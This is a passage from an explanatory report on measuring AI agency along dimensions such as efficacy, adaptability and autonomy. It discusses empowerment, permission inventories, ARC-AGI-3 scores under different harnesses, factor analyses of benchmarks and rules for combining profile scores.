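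Empowerment also depends on how many steps it covers, so an evaluator who reports it must state the number. Salge and colleagues describe a grid in which a system can move in four directions or stay put. In two steps it has 25 possible sequences of actions, but on open ground they lead to only 13 different squares, which gives an empowerment of 3.7 bits. From a corner they lead to six squares, which gives 2.6 bits.

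Read-only access should give 0 bits, but to get this result in every case, an evaluator has to define S as the state of the outside records, not as whatever the system sees. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also expect a value near zero for systems that only observe. The original definition gives 0 bits for a camera that always points at the same spot, but 2 bits for a system that can open any of four different documents, because that system controls what it senses next even though it changes nothing.

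Empowerment can also understate an agent's effects, which is more dangerous than overstating them. Klyubin and colleagues deliberately count only effects that the agent can sense, so a program that emails thousands of strangers and never receives a reply could have no empowerment from doing so. Empowerment also doesn't measure how much the results matter. A choice among four screen colours counts as 2 bits, while a choice of whether to pay a million euros counts as 1.

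### Putting bits on a scale from 0 to 1

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest using empowerment to place systems in their matrix. They describe it as a value between 0 and 1, with constrained impact below 0.33, intermediate impact from 0.33 to 0.67, and comprehensive impact above 0.67. They attribute this scale to Klyubin and colleagues, who measure empowerment in bits. Salge and colleagues state that empowerment can take any non-negative value, and the assistant's four hotel options give it a value above 1.

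Converting bits to a 0-to-1 scale means dividing by a maximum, and the choice of maximum can reverse a ranking. One option is the highest value possible with the system's own set of actions. A light switch has two actions with two results, which gives it 1 bit out of a possible 1, so it scores 1 and counts as comprehensive. A system with 1,000 actions and 500 distinguishable results has almost 9 bits out of a possible 10, so it scores only 0.90. This ratio measures how few of a system's actions are redundant, not how much the system can change.

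A fair comparison needs one maximum for all the systems, based on every possible state of the shared environment. This maximum can be calculated for a puzzle such as the Tower of Hanoi, which with four disks and three rods has 81 arrangements and so a maximum of 6.3 bits. Nobody can list every possible state of a bank or a hospital.

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, estimate empowerment from text records of what agents did, without listing states. They train a neural network to predict which later observations are likely, first from the current situation alone and then with the agent's action added. The more the action improves the predictions, the higher the empowerment estimate. In text versions of a grid game and the Tower of Hanoi, the estimates correlated with exact values at 0.80 to 0.94. An agent enclosed by fixed boxes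 scored lowest, one with an open route scored higher, and one that could push the boxes scored highest.

Song and colleagues also applied the method to web browsing and tool use, where estimated empowerment rose with task success. However, they average over the actions an agent actually takes rather than looking for the maximum. An agent that always does the same thing in the same situation would score 0, however much access it had, unless the evaluator varied its goals, as Song and colleagues did. Their estimate helps detect influence that no task score captures, but it can't show how much damage an agent's permissions would allow.

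### An inventory of permissions

A more practical way to assess efficacy is to list what the system can reach. For each tool, the evaluator records whether it can read or write, whether anyone can undo its actions, whom or what they affect, and what limits apply. An inventory for the Lisbon assistant might look like this:

| Tool | Access | Undoing an action | Reach | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
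| Flight search | Read | Nothing to undo | Public fares | 200 searches a day |
| Calendar | Read and write | Easy | The user's own appointments | None |
| Email | Read and write | Impossible once sent | Anyone with an address | 20 messages a day |
| Hotel booking | Write | Free until the cancellation deadline | Hotels on one site | Four nights |
| Payment card | Write | Only by refund | Any online shop | 300 euros per payment, 900 in total |

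The flight search is at level 3 of Safin and Balta's five levels of agency, the calendar at level 4 and the card at level 5. They judge reversibility by how difficult or expensive an action is to undo in practice, so a rating can change over time. The hotel booking moves from level 4 to level 5 when free cancellation ends.

The limits column needs particular care. A cap of 300 euros per payment does little to limit spending without a cap on the total, because the assistant could make a hundred payments. It also matters who enforces the cap, because the assistant can't make payments that the card company rejects, but it could ignore a limit that is only written in the prompt.

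In May 2026, Safin and Balta proposed that a new tool increases agency only if it expands what the system can accomplish for the task at hand. Counting tools is therefore not enough, since a second flight search that lists the same fares would add nothing. The payment card adds a great deal, because without it the assistant can plan the trip but not buy it. An evaluator can apply this rule by listing the outcomes the system could reach without the tool, then adding the tool and checking whether the list grows.

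The evaluator should test tools in combination, because two modest permissions can together allow much more than either does alone. An assistant that can read email and use a browser could request a password reset for another account and open the link in the email. A tool that runs code is even harder to describe in one row, because it can access anything the computer can.

Safin and Balta's rule suits a designer who wants to give a system no more than it needs, but it is less suitable for assessing risk. An assistant doesn't need permission to delete the user's photographs to book a hotel, so by their rule that permission adds no agency, but the assistant could still delete the photographs by mistake. An inventory should include such permissions and mark them as unnecessary. Because an inventory describes only what a system could do, records of use are also needed to find out how often the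 system takes irreversible actions.

### Testing with unfamiliar conditions

Adaptability is harder to inspect, because no list of tools shows what a system will do when one of them stops working. The basic test is to let a system practise under one set of conditions, change something, and compare the results. Lassiter and Bent give a simple ratio for this:

robustness = accuracy after the change / accuracy before the change, up to a maximum of 1

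If the Lisbon assistant completes 80 percent of bookings on the usual site and 60 percent after a redesign, its score is the ratio of the two, 0.75. An assistant that completes only 10 percent both times scores 1, so the evaluator should report both success rates as well as the ratio.

The type of change also matters. In Lassiter and Bent's example, a system reads out graduates' names from a table after someone has swapped the first-name and surname columns. This tests whether the system can handle a new layout, since only the position of the information has changed. The problem is different when an airline starts charging for ticket changes, because the assistant's old plan still works but now costs money. A thorough test would include layout changes, missing tools and altered rules, and score each kind separately.

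A fall in accuracy could simply mean that the changed task is harder. To check, the evaluator can ask people who have seen neither version to try both. If they do equally well on each, the system probably scored lower because it had trouble adapting.

Static question sets can't measure how a system affects its environment or adapts to the unexpected. One answer doesn't affect the next question, so the system never has to explore, notice that a plan has failed or recover from a mistake. Developers can also train the system on similar questions until very little in the test is unfamiliar.

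Keeping test questions secret helps less than it seems to, because developers can train a model on similar questions. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) says it believes this happened with its earlier tests, which used coloured grid puzzles with private answers. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the successful reasoning. Repeated millions of times, this training also covers the private puzzles if they resemble the public ones. As evidence, the foundation cites a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to the puzzles' colours, although the prompt had mentioned neither the test nor the colours. This shows that the model knew the format, but not how much that knowledge improved its score.

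### ARC-AGI-3

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test adaptation through interaction. It consists of simple visual games on a 64 by 64 grid. Depending on the game, a player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or even the aim. The player has to experiment, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to win.

Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so general knowledge helps little. The designers ran programs that pressed buttons at random for up to a million steps, to check that luck alone would not beat any level after the first. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both with less than half the code of two separate programs.

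*Schema* (2026), a paper on agents that write programs to model unfamiliar surroundings, lists 25 public games, 55 semi-private games that the organisers use for official scores and 55 private games for competitions. Outside researchers generally have to use the public games, which are also the ones developers can practise on.

The score depends on efficiency as well as success. It compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number taken by people playing for the first time, gives later levels more weight, and applies a quadratic penalty for extra actions. A system that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets a quarter of the credit for that level, and one that needs ten times as many gets a hundredth. A system that scores 1 percent may therefore have solved more than 1 percent of the levels, but inefficiently.

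The score counts only actions that affect the game. A system can reason for hours, or write a simulation of the game and test plans in it, without losing points, so the score doesn't reflect the time or computation spent on thinking. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?* (2026) explains that restarting a level does count as an action. This scoring makes sense if the aim is to penalise blind trial and error, which would be costly on a real booking site.

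The foundation reports that humans can solve 100 percent of the games. This is partly because designers tested each game on people and kept only the games that met a standard for human performance. The figure shows that the games are fair to people, but it doesn't mean that every person can solve every game.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

According to *ARC-AGI-3*, leading AI systems scored below 1 percent in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that two later models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored 0.43 percent and 0.18 percent on the semi-private games.

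In July 2026, OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that the official scaffold was limiting its models' performance. When GPT-5.6 Sol could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long conversations instead of losing them, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

ARC Prize now publishes results for two scaffolds. In the Standard harness, according to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compresses longer conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got very different scores in the two harnesses, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from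 a harness, not the model*.

| Model | Harness | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% | About $26,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% | About $19,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra, reasoning effort set to none | Provider Adapter | 96.7% | Not given |

Many reports, including TNW's, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent. TNW later pointed out that these figures come from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent and Sol 7.8 percent, which is still an eightfold improvement.

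The model is the same in all three Astra runs, so the 37-point gap comes from the setup around it. Memory seems to be the main reason, because a player who forgets why an earlier experiment failed may have to repeat it. Astra did far better in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. The lower score is therefore weak evidence that Astra can't work out unfamiliar rules, but it does show that Astra is worse at working them out when it has only its own notes.

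The 99.9 percent figure depends on the harness as well as the model, so anyone making a claim about adaptability has to name the harness. The right harness depends on the comparison. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different developers because it gives them all the same support. The adapter is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, since human players also remember their own reasoning, and nothing in ARC Prize's description suggests that the adapter gives hints about the games. A company choosing a product needs results from the harness it will use.

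ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. It wrote down the rules of a game as short logical statements in its own notation. This looks like real adaptation rather than a lucky search. The organisers don't release the semi-private games used for the official scores, so Astra should not have seen them before. But the 25 public games had been available for about six months, and we can't tell from the scores how much Astra had practised on those or similar games. The foundation's account of its earlier tests gives reason to ask about such practice.

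The games are also easier to adapt to than most workplaces. Nothing changes while the player thinks, no other people are involved, there is always a way to win, and the player can restart a level after a mistake. A travel assistant facing an airline strike has to act before other passengers take the remaining seats, and it can't restart the day. Astra's results are strong evidence that a system can discover the rules of small, stable worlds, but weaker evidence that it would handle the strike. A score of 99.9 percent also leaves almost no room for the test to show which systems adapt better.

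### Whether lasting learning should count

The working dimension of adaptability covers only how a system copes with the unexpected, whereas Bent grades systems on how they improve over time. At her lowest level, a system improves only when someone retrains it on a batch of examples. At the middle level, it learns while in use, and at the top level, it also combines lessons from different areas and gets better at learning.

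There is a good case for counting lasting learning. An assistant that struggles with the same redesigned website every time it visits is less adaptable, in the ordinary sense, than one that struggles only the first time. Learning also affects supervision, because a system that changes in use may no longer behave as it did when evaluators tested it.

The distinction is hard to apply to ARC-AGI-3. A player who discovers on level 1 that red blocks are dangerous and avoids them on level 6 has learned something lasting if each level is a separate task, but has only coped if the whole game is one task. Astra's notes and saved reasoning raise the same problem, since they let Astra use what it has learned without any change to the model.

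The strongest reason to keep lasting learning out of the adaptability score is that a setting often determines whether a system retains what it learns. A company may erase a travel assistant's memory after each trip to protect customers' privacy. The assistant then can't learn from one trip to the next, but it is no worse at getting around a broken website. Learning can also make a system worse, for example if it permanently stops using an airline after one failed payment.

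An evaluator can measure adaptability and learning in the same experiment. The assistant first has to book a trip on a site that has been redesigned, with no warning of the change. Its success and the number of actions it takes count towards adaptability. A week later, it books a similar trip on the same site, with whatever memory its deployer normally allows. If it needed 30 actions the first time and 12 the second, the reduction is evidence of learning. A control assistant with its memory erased should also attempt the second trip, in case that trip was easier.

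## Telling agency apart from general capability

A stronger model usually finishes longer tasks, needs less help and copes better when a website changes. General capability is how well a model performs across tests of knowledge, reasoning and skill. If all five dimensions rose with it, an agentic profile would repeat, with more effort, what ordinary benchmarks already show.

### Two positions on generality

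Shavit and colleagues treat agenticness as separate from task performance and generality, but add that gains in either may "unlock" a system's ability to act as an agent. For example, nobody would let a model book flights if it misread one departure time in five, but a better model that misread only one in ten thousand would be worth connecting to the same booking tools.

However, their definition makes agency harder to distinguish from general capability because it counts reliability and the range of a system's goals. A model that only answers questions would count as more agentic just because it made fewer mistakes or covered another subject.

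Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include generality as a dimension of agency. Their five levels cover a single task (G.1), a family of related tasks (G.2), several domains that need different cognitive abilities (G.3), most human cognitive domains (G.4) and all human cognitive domains (G.5). They rate AlphaGo G.1, a Waymo car G.2, and both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools G.3. They want the levels to help regulators judge whether rules for one sector are enough, because a general system may carry risks from one sector into another.

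A drawback of their approach is that ChatGPT-3.5 outranks a driverless car on generality, one of the four dimensions of agency, because it can translate and give advice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools is one level above ChatGPT-3.5 on each of the other three dimensions but the same on generality, so generality doesn't capture what most people would call the increase in agency. But if generality were left out, an assistant that can book trips, file taxes and run a shop would look the same as one that can only book trips, unless breadth counted towards goal complexity, as it does for Shavit and colleagues.

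### Cases where agency and capability come apart

Suppose a company runs one of the best available models as a reference service. The model answers questions in physics, law and medicine better than most specialists, but it has no tools and keeps no memory between conversations. Its general capability is very high, but its autonomy and efficacy are low, because it only responds to questions and affects the world only through the people who read its answers.

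A small business might instead connect an outdated model to its customer database, email and bank account, and let it run overnight. The model often misunderstands what it reads, so its general capability and goal complexity are low. But its permitted autonomy and efficacy are high, and it could delete ten thousand records before anyone arrives for work.

A system can perform at a superhuman level without being generally capable. AlphaGo can only play Go, yet Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate its autonomy at A.3, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools.

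None of these cases separates capability from goal complexity or adaptability. A system probably couldn't reliably complete three-day engineering projects, or reroute a tour group during a strike, without being good at reasoning. Evaluators also measure both dimensions by success, so the scores partly reflect capability. Goal-directedness is easier to separate, because Everitt and colleagues divided each model's result by what its ability should have allowed. It is therefore easy to defend the claim that agency is distinct from capability for efficacy and permitted autonomy, but much harder for goal complexity and adaptability.

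### Is there anything beyond a general factor?

Researchers often use principal component analysis to check whether agentic tests provide information that other tests don't. They arrange scores in a grid with a row for each model and a column for each test. The first component is the weighted sum of test scores that varies most between models. The second is the weighted sum that varies most between models while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

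If K tests all correlate with one another at r, and the researchers first put the scores on a common scale, then

share of variation in the first component = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

If every pair of four tests correlates at 0.9, the first principal component accounts for (1 + 3 × 0.9)/4, or 92.5 percent, of the variance in standardized scores. A large first component therefore means that models good at one test tend to be good at the others, but it doesn't show why.

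Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this method to tests created since 2023 and models with scores on at least eight of them. The first component captured about half the variation. All the weights Epoch AI lists for it are positive, including those for science questions (0.30 for GPQA Diamond), competition maths (0.28) and SWE-bench Verified (0.23), where models repair real software. Models that are better at agentic programming therefore tend to be better at answering questions too.

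The second component looked more like agency. Its largest positive weights were for The Agent Company, which simulates office work (0.42); OSUniverse (0.37) and OSWorld (0.35), which test operating a computer; and a factory-building game (0.33). The squares of these weights add up to about 0.54, so the four tests make up just over half of the component. Two vision tests and one test of very hard maths had negative weights. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, which explains the name "Claudiness".

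This is weak evidence for a separate agentic ability. The component was only borderline larger than those Epoch AI found in random data. Many scores were also missing, and Epoch AI filled each gap from the five most similar models, which could strengthen a pattern shared by one developer's models. The component shows how a model's strengths are distributed once its overall level is set aside, so a low score doesn't mean that a model is bad at agentic work. GPT-5 was among the bottom five and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the top five, although GPT-5's time horizon was more than three times as long.

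Other analyses also find a dominant general factor, though its size varies. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) analyses scores from 2019 to 2025 and summarises an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers more models than Krakauer's.

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variation explained by the main factor |
|---|---|---|---|
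| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | About 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer, models with complete scores | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 4 | 92% |
| Krakauer, September 2024 onwards | 4 | 4 | 64% |

Alongside the 66 percent result, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports a second factor that mixed reading and writing with specialist knowledge. Krakauer links the fall from 92 to 64 percent to the arrival of models trained to reason at length, but accepts that four models are too few to confirm the link.

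His tests also can't show whether agency is separate from general capability. All five are sets of questions or short programming problems, so the 90 percent figure shows only that scores on such tests are correlated. His wider data included SWE-bench Verified, but only 21 percent of the models had a score on it.

Comparing models of different ages also inflates the correlation between benchmarks. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 even between benchmarks from different categories. But it warns that a model from 2019 will do worse than one from 2025 on almost any test. Scores on two unrelated skills would also correlate if developers improved both every year.

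Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce the same correlations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs every task, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, developers must work on each ability separately, but customers want all of them, so all the scores rise together. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic programming and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths. If the world is contingent, agency and general capability could quickly stop rising together once developers' priorities changed.

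In contrast to Epoch AI's correlations, *APTBench* (2025) reports that general benchmarks predict agentic performance poorly. It also reports that a few models do well on all kinds of agentic tests, which suggests a general "agentic ability". Scores on SWE-bench Verified ranged from about 20 to over 60, while scores on the general benchmarks had converged. This convergence helps explain the poor predictions, because if every model scores around 90 percent on a test, that test can't predict much, even if the ability it measures matters a great deal. Harder tests of knowledge and reasoning might have predicted agentic performance well.

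### Removing general capability from the scores

*AGC-Bench* (2026), a study of creativity in 83 models, uses a method that would suit agency better. One factor explained 81.5 percent of the variation across six creative domains. After the researchers removed from each score whatever a test of reasoning by analogy could predict, one factor still explained 76.8 percent of the remaining variation.

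Evaluators could do the same with agentic tests. The correlation between two tests after removing general capability, g, is

partial correlation = (r₁₂ − r₁g × r₂g) / √((1 − r₁g²)(1 − r₂g²))

Suppose the tests correlate at 0.7 with each other and each correlates at 0.8 with general capability. Their partial correlation, controlling for general capability, is 0.06/0.36, or about 0.17, so general capability accounts for most of the agreement between them. If they correlated at 0.85 with each other, the partial correlation would be 0.58, which would be good evidence that they share something besides general capability.

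This works only if the measure of general capability is accurate. If a noisier measure correlates with each test at only 0.7, the first result rises from 0.17 to 0.41, which greatly overstates how much the tests share. *AGC-Bench* is open to this objection because its single test of letter puzzles is a narrow measure of reasoning.

Some differences between agents don't appear in scores. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) applies factor analysis to how models work rather than how well they perform. One factor is how much a model states and follows plans. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on it, while GPT-5.1, o3 and o4-mini scored lowest. Like Claudiness, this factor partly separates one company's models from another's. It probably describes a working style more than an ability, since a model that states no plan may still have one.

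A more basic limit on all these analyses is that agentic benchmarks mostly record success. Lassiter and Bent object that the tests in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* measure specific capabilities rather than components of agenticness. Benchmark scores don't show whether a company requires approval for payments or how much its agent can spend. A general factor in the scores is therefore evidence about goal complexity and perhaps adaptability, but not about efficacy or permitted autonomy.

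For language models, generality is close to what the general factor already summarises, which is a tendency to do well across different domains. It is more useful reported alongside an agentic profile than included in it. An evaluator can report a model's general capability separately and name the domains in which it measured goal complexity. A regulator then learns how broad the system is, and a chatbot isn't rated as more agentic because it learned to translate.

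### The same model in different scaffolds

Putting one model in two scaffolds is a more direct test, because its general capability stays the same. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, which covers 21,730 runs of nine models, includes such comparisons. A scaffold designed for the task beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and in 11 of 12 on a set of software repairs. On a web-browsing test, Claude models did better in one scaffold and OpenAI's models in the other. The paper's example of a ninefold difference in cost doesn't isolate the scaffold, because it compares GPT-5 in one with Claude Sonnet 4 in another.

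CORE-Bench Hard gives an agent the code from a published scientific paper. The agent must install the software, run it and answer questions about the results. In December 2025, the leaderboard's team published *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, which compares their own scaffold, CORE-Agent, with Anthropic's Claude Code.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
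| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |

Opus 4.5 scored even lower, 33 percent, in the general-purpose scaffold, according to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. Claude Code also cost less. The leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* lists $87 for the run that scored 78 percent and $169 for the one that scored 42 percent.

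The team later corrected grading errors and removed an impossible task, which raised the score from 78 to 95 percent. The scaffold did not cause that increase, so the fair comparison is between 42 and 78 percent.

Which model scores higher depends on the scaffold. Opus 4.1 leads Opus 4.5 by 9 points in CORE-Agent but trails it by 36 in Claude Code. Averaged over both scaffolds, Opus 4.5 is 13 points ahead, and averaged over both models, Claude Code is also 13 points ahead. These averages describe neither model well, because switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score by 36 points and lowered Opus 4.1's by 9. Most of the effect comes from the combination of model and scaffold, so it makes little sense to ask what share of the 78 percent is due to the model.

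Each of these scores comes from one run of 45 tasks. The 9-point fall for Opus 4.1 is only four tasks and could be chance. The 36-point gain for Opus 4.5 is 16 tasks, which is much harder to attribute to chance. The team isn't sure of the cause. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones.

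### Evidence that the scaffold hardly matters

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that the scaffold had almost no effect, even though it used one of the same models and the same Claude Code scaffold. METR compared Claude Code with ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7 percent of random resamples of the data, about what chance would produce if the two were equally good. For GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex scaffold beat METR's own in 14.5 percent of resamples, so Codex may have been slightly worse.

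The two commercial products, Claude Code and Codex, normally have a user present, but METR tested them without one. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, even though no user was there to reply. METR also describes its setup of the two products as unpolished, and thinks modest changes to Claude Code could improve its results somewhat.

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, estimated an even smaller contribution from the scaffold. They ran three models in two scaffolds more than 25,000 times, on tasks from eight scientific domains. They also used separate questions to estimate each model's knowledge and reasoning ability in each domain. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 percent of the variation that their statistical model explained, the task's domain and scope for 30.1 percent, and the scaffold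 for 1.5 percent.

This is the best evidence here that general capability drives agentic success, because the researchers measured reasoning with questions and then used the results to predict performance on tasks with tools. But the percentages depend on how much the researchers varied each factor. The models ranged from GPT-4o (2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (late 2025), while both scaffolds ran a model in a similar loop with the same tools. If the researchers had compared two similar models in very different scaffolds, the model would have seemed less important.

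Ríos-García and colleagues also found a failing that general capability did not seem to fix. In 68 percent of runs, agents ignored evidence they had gathered, and they revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26 percent. Stronger models formed more hypotheses and collected more evidence, but reasoned in a similar overall pattern. A system can therefore become more successful without getting much better at revising its beliefs, which matters for adaptability. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in these records and was also one of the models tested.

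The scaffold results can be reconciled. Two loops that let a model use tools and see the results may give similar scores. A scaffold matters much more if it leaves out something the model needs, as GPT-6 Astra's lower score on ARC-AGI-3 with only its own notes suggests, or if it includes instructions that don't suit the model. None of these studies compares a model with tools to one without, although adding tools is the change most likely to affect agency.

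### Model or system?

Efficacy and permitted autonomy are properties of a deployed system. A developer can't say how much money a model controls until someone connects it to an account. Feng and colleagues argue that a very capable model may have very little autonomy, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that the same model may have very different agentic profiles depending on its scaffold and environment.

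Goal complexity and adaptability depend on both the model and its setup, so an evaluator should attribute those scores to the combination, such as "Opus 4.5 in Claude Code". If a developer wants a figure for the model alone, the range of scores across several good scaffolds is less misleading than a single score. The highest score shows what the model can do with suitable support, though a better scaffold might raise it. The case for treating a score as a property of the model is strongest for goal-directedness, because the models' ranking was stable in Everitt and colleagues' block-stacking tasks.

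### A check for evaluators

An evaluator can start with pairs of models that have similar general capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, is convenient for finding them. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and cautions that highly specialised models may score low despite being very capable in their field. The index includes agentic tests such as OSWorld, so matching models by index score partly matches them on agency too. An average of scores on difficult question-only tests would be a cleaner basis for matching.

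Both models in a pair should come from about the same period and be tested with the same scaffold, permissions and tasks. If one completes much longer tasks or recovers from more failures, the agentic tests have added information. The difference has to be large, since time horizon estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two.

The other half of the check changes one part of a system at a time. For the Lisbon assistant, the definitions of the five dimensions suggest these results:

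| Dimension | Same model, with booking tools added | Same tools and permissions, with a stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Little change | Could rise or fall |
| Goal complexity | Rises, because it can now book the trip as well as plan it | Rises |
| Autonomy | Possible autonomy rises; permitted autonomy depends on the approval rules | Possible autonomy rises; permitted autonomy stays the same |
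| Efficacy | Rises sharply | Stays about the same |
| Adaptability | May rise, because it can look for alternatives | Rises |

These are predictions to test. For example, the prediction in the efficacy row could be wrong for an open-ended tool, such as one that runs code, because a stronger model may find uses for it that a weaker one would miss. The evaluator should also run all four combinations of two models and two setups, since the Opus results show that a change can help one model without helping another.

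If adding tools raises only a system's efficacy and permitted autonomy, the company's own choices have made the system more agentic, and the company can reverse them by withdrawing access. If installing a new model raises goal complexity and adaptability, the system can do more with the same permissions, so the company should reconsider which actions need approval.

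## Combining the scores into a profile

A system's agentic profile lists its score on each dimension separately. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel published four such profiles in 2025, using their scales from 0 to 5.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
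| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The scores are two researchers' judgements, and developers have since replaced the versions they rated. Some were debatable even then. AlphaGo gets 3 for autonomy because people start and end its games, handle technical problems and make sure it follows tournament rules. But it chooses every move alone, which could also fit level 4, where a system does everything itself in certain circumstances.

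Kasirzadeh and Gabriel draw each profile as a four-sided figure with one corner on each axis. Readers tend to compare such figures by area, but the area depends on the order of the axes. For example, AlphaGo's figure grows from 5 square units to 6 if the efficacy and goal complexity axes swap places. Bent instead places each dimension on an inner, middle or outer ring. A table of numbers is harder to misread than either drawing, though it is less engaging.

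### Adding the scores

The obvious way to get one number is to add the four scores. The totals then depend on how much generality counts:

| System | Plain sum | Generality doubled | Generality tripled | Generality left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 13 | 16 | 19 | 10 |
| Waymo car | 14 | 16 | 18 | 12 |

In the unweighted sum, a chatbot that can only answer messages scores three points higher than AlphaGo, mostly because it can talk about many subjects. Waymo scores one point higher than Claude, but doubling the weight of generality ties them, and tripling it puts Claude ahead.

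The ranking changes so easily because the levels are ordinal: they give an order but no distances. Suppose an evaluator thinks that the step from one family of tasks (G.2) to several different domains (G.3) is especially large, and numbers the six levels of generality 0, 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7. Every system's level and the order of the levels stay the same, but Claude now scores higher than Waymo, 15 to 14. Examining the two systems more closely wouldn't show which numbering is right. A sum of such levels has no fixed meaning until something outside the scales determines how much each step counts.

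Adding the scores also lets a low score on one dimension offset a high score on another. A simple program that opens a dam's gates at a fixed water level might rate 4 for autonomy, 4 for efficacy, and 1 each for goal complexity and generality. Its total would be 10, the same as ChatGPT-3.5's, even though the dam program could flood a valley and ChatGPT-3.5 could not.

### Other ways to combine them

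Choosing different weights doesn't solve the problem, since a weight is just another way of stretching a scale. Other rules treat uneven profiles differently:

| Rule | AlphaGo | ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Waymo car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 1.57 | 2.45 | 3.22 | 3.36 |
| Lowest score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Highest score | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The geometric mean, the fourth root of the product of the four scores, penalises uneven scores. The dam program gets 2, below ChatGPT-3.5. A zero on any dimension makes the whole result zero. That would make sense for goal-directedness, which the other dimensions presuppose, but it is arbitrary for the others. Feng and colleagues' autonomy scale starts at 1, so switching to it could raise a system's result above zero without any change to the system.

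Ranking each system by its lowest score puts Claude first and Waymo level with ChatGPT-3.5. This rule suits cases where every dimension is necessary, such as deciding whether a system could take over a varied job without help. But it assumes that a 2 for generality is as low as a 2 for autonomy, and nobody has shown that the scales match.

The highest score is more useful for safety than the average. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* rates systems from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions of risk and classifies any system with at least one 3 as high risk. Its example of a decision support system averages 1.42 but is still high risk because it handles regulated data. The framework also uses the average to separate low from medium risk, but this never changes the result, because a system with no 3s and at least one 2 is already medium risk, and a system with only 1s always averages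 1.

With this rule, one wrong rating can change a system's tier. In one of the framework's examples, an agent that makes purchases and payments gets a 1 for "action authority", the score for systems that only read or advise. Its "full transaction execution authority" should earn a 3. The error puts it a tier below the agent that gives advice.

Dung offers a rule that needs no weights. One system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Claude ranks above ChatGPT-3.5 because it is higher on three dimensions and equal on generality. The rule doesn't rank Claude against Waymo, because Waymo has more autonomy and efficacy but less generality. It uses only the order of the levels, so renumbering them in the same order can't change the result.

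The drawback is that the rule leaves many pairs unranked. It ranks three of the six possible pairs among these four systems. If generality were left out, it would rank five, and Waymo would come above Claude. Those two systems are therefore unranked only because generality is included, and there is disagreement about whether it is part of agency.

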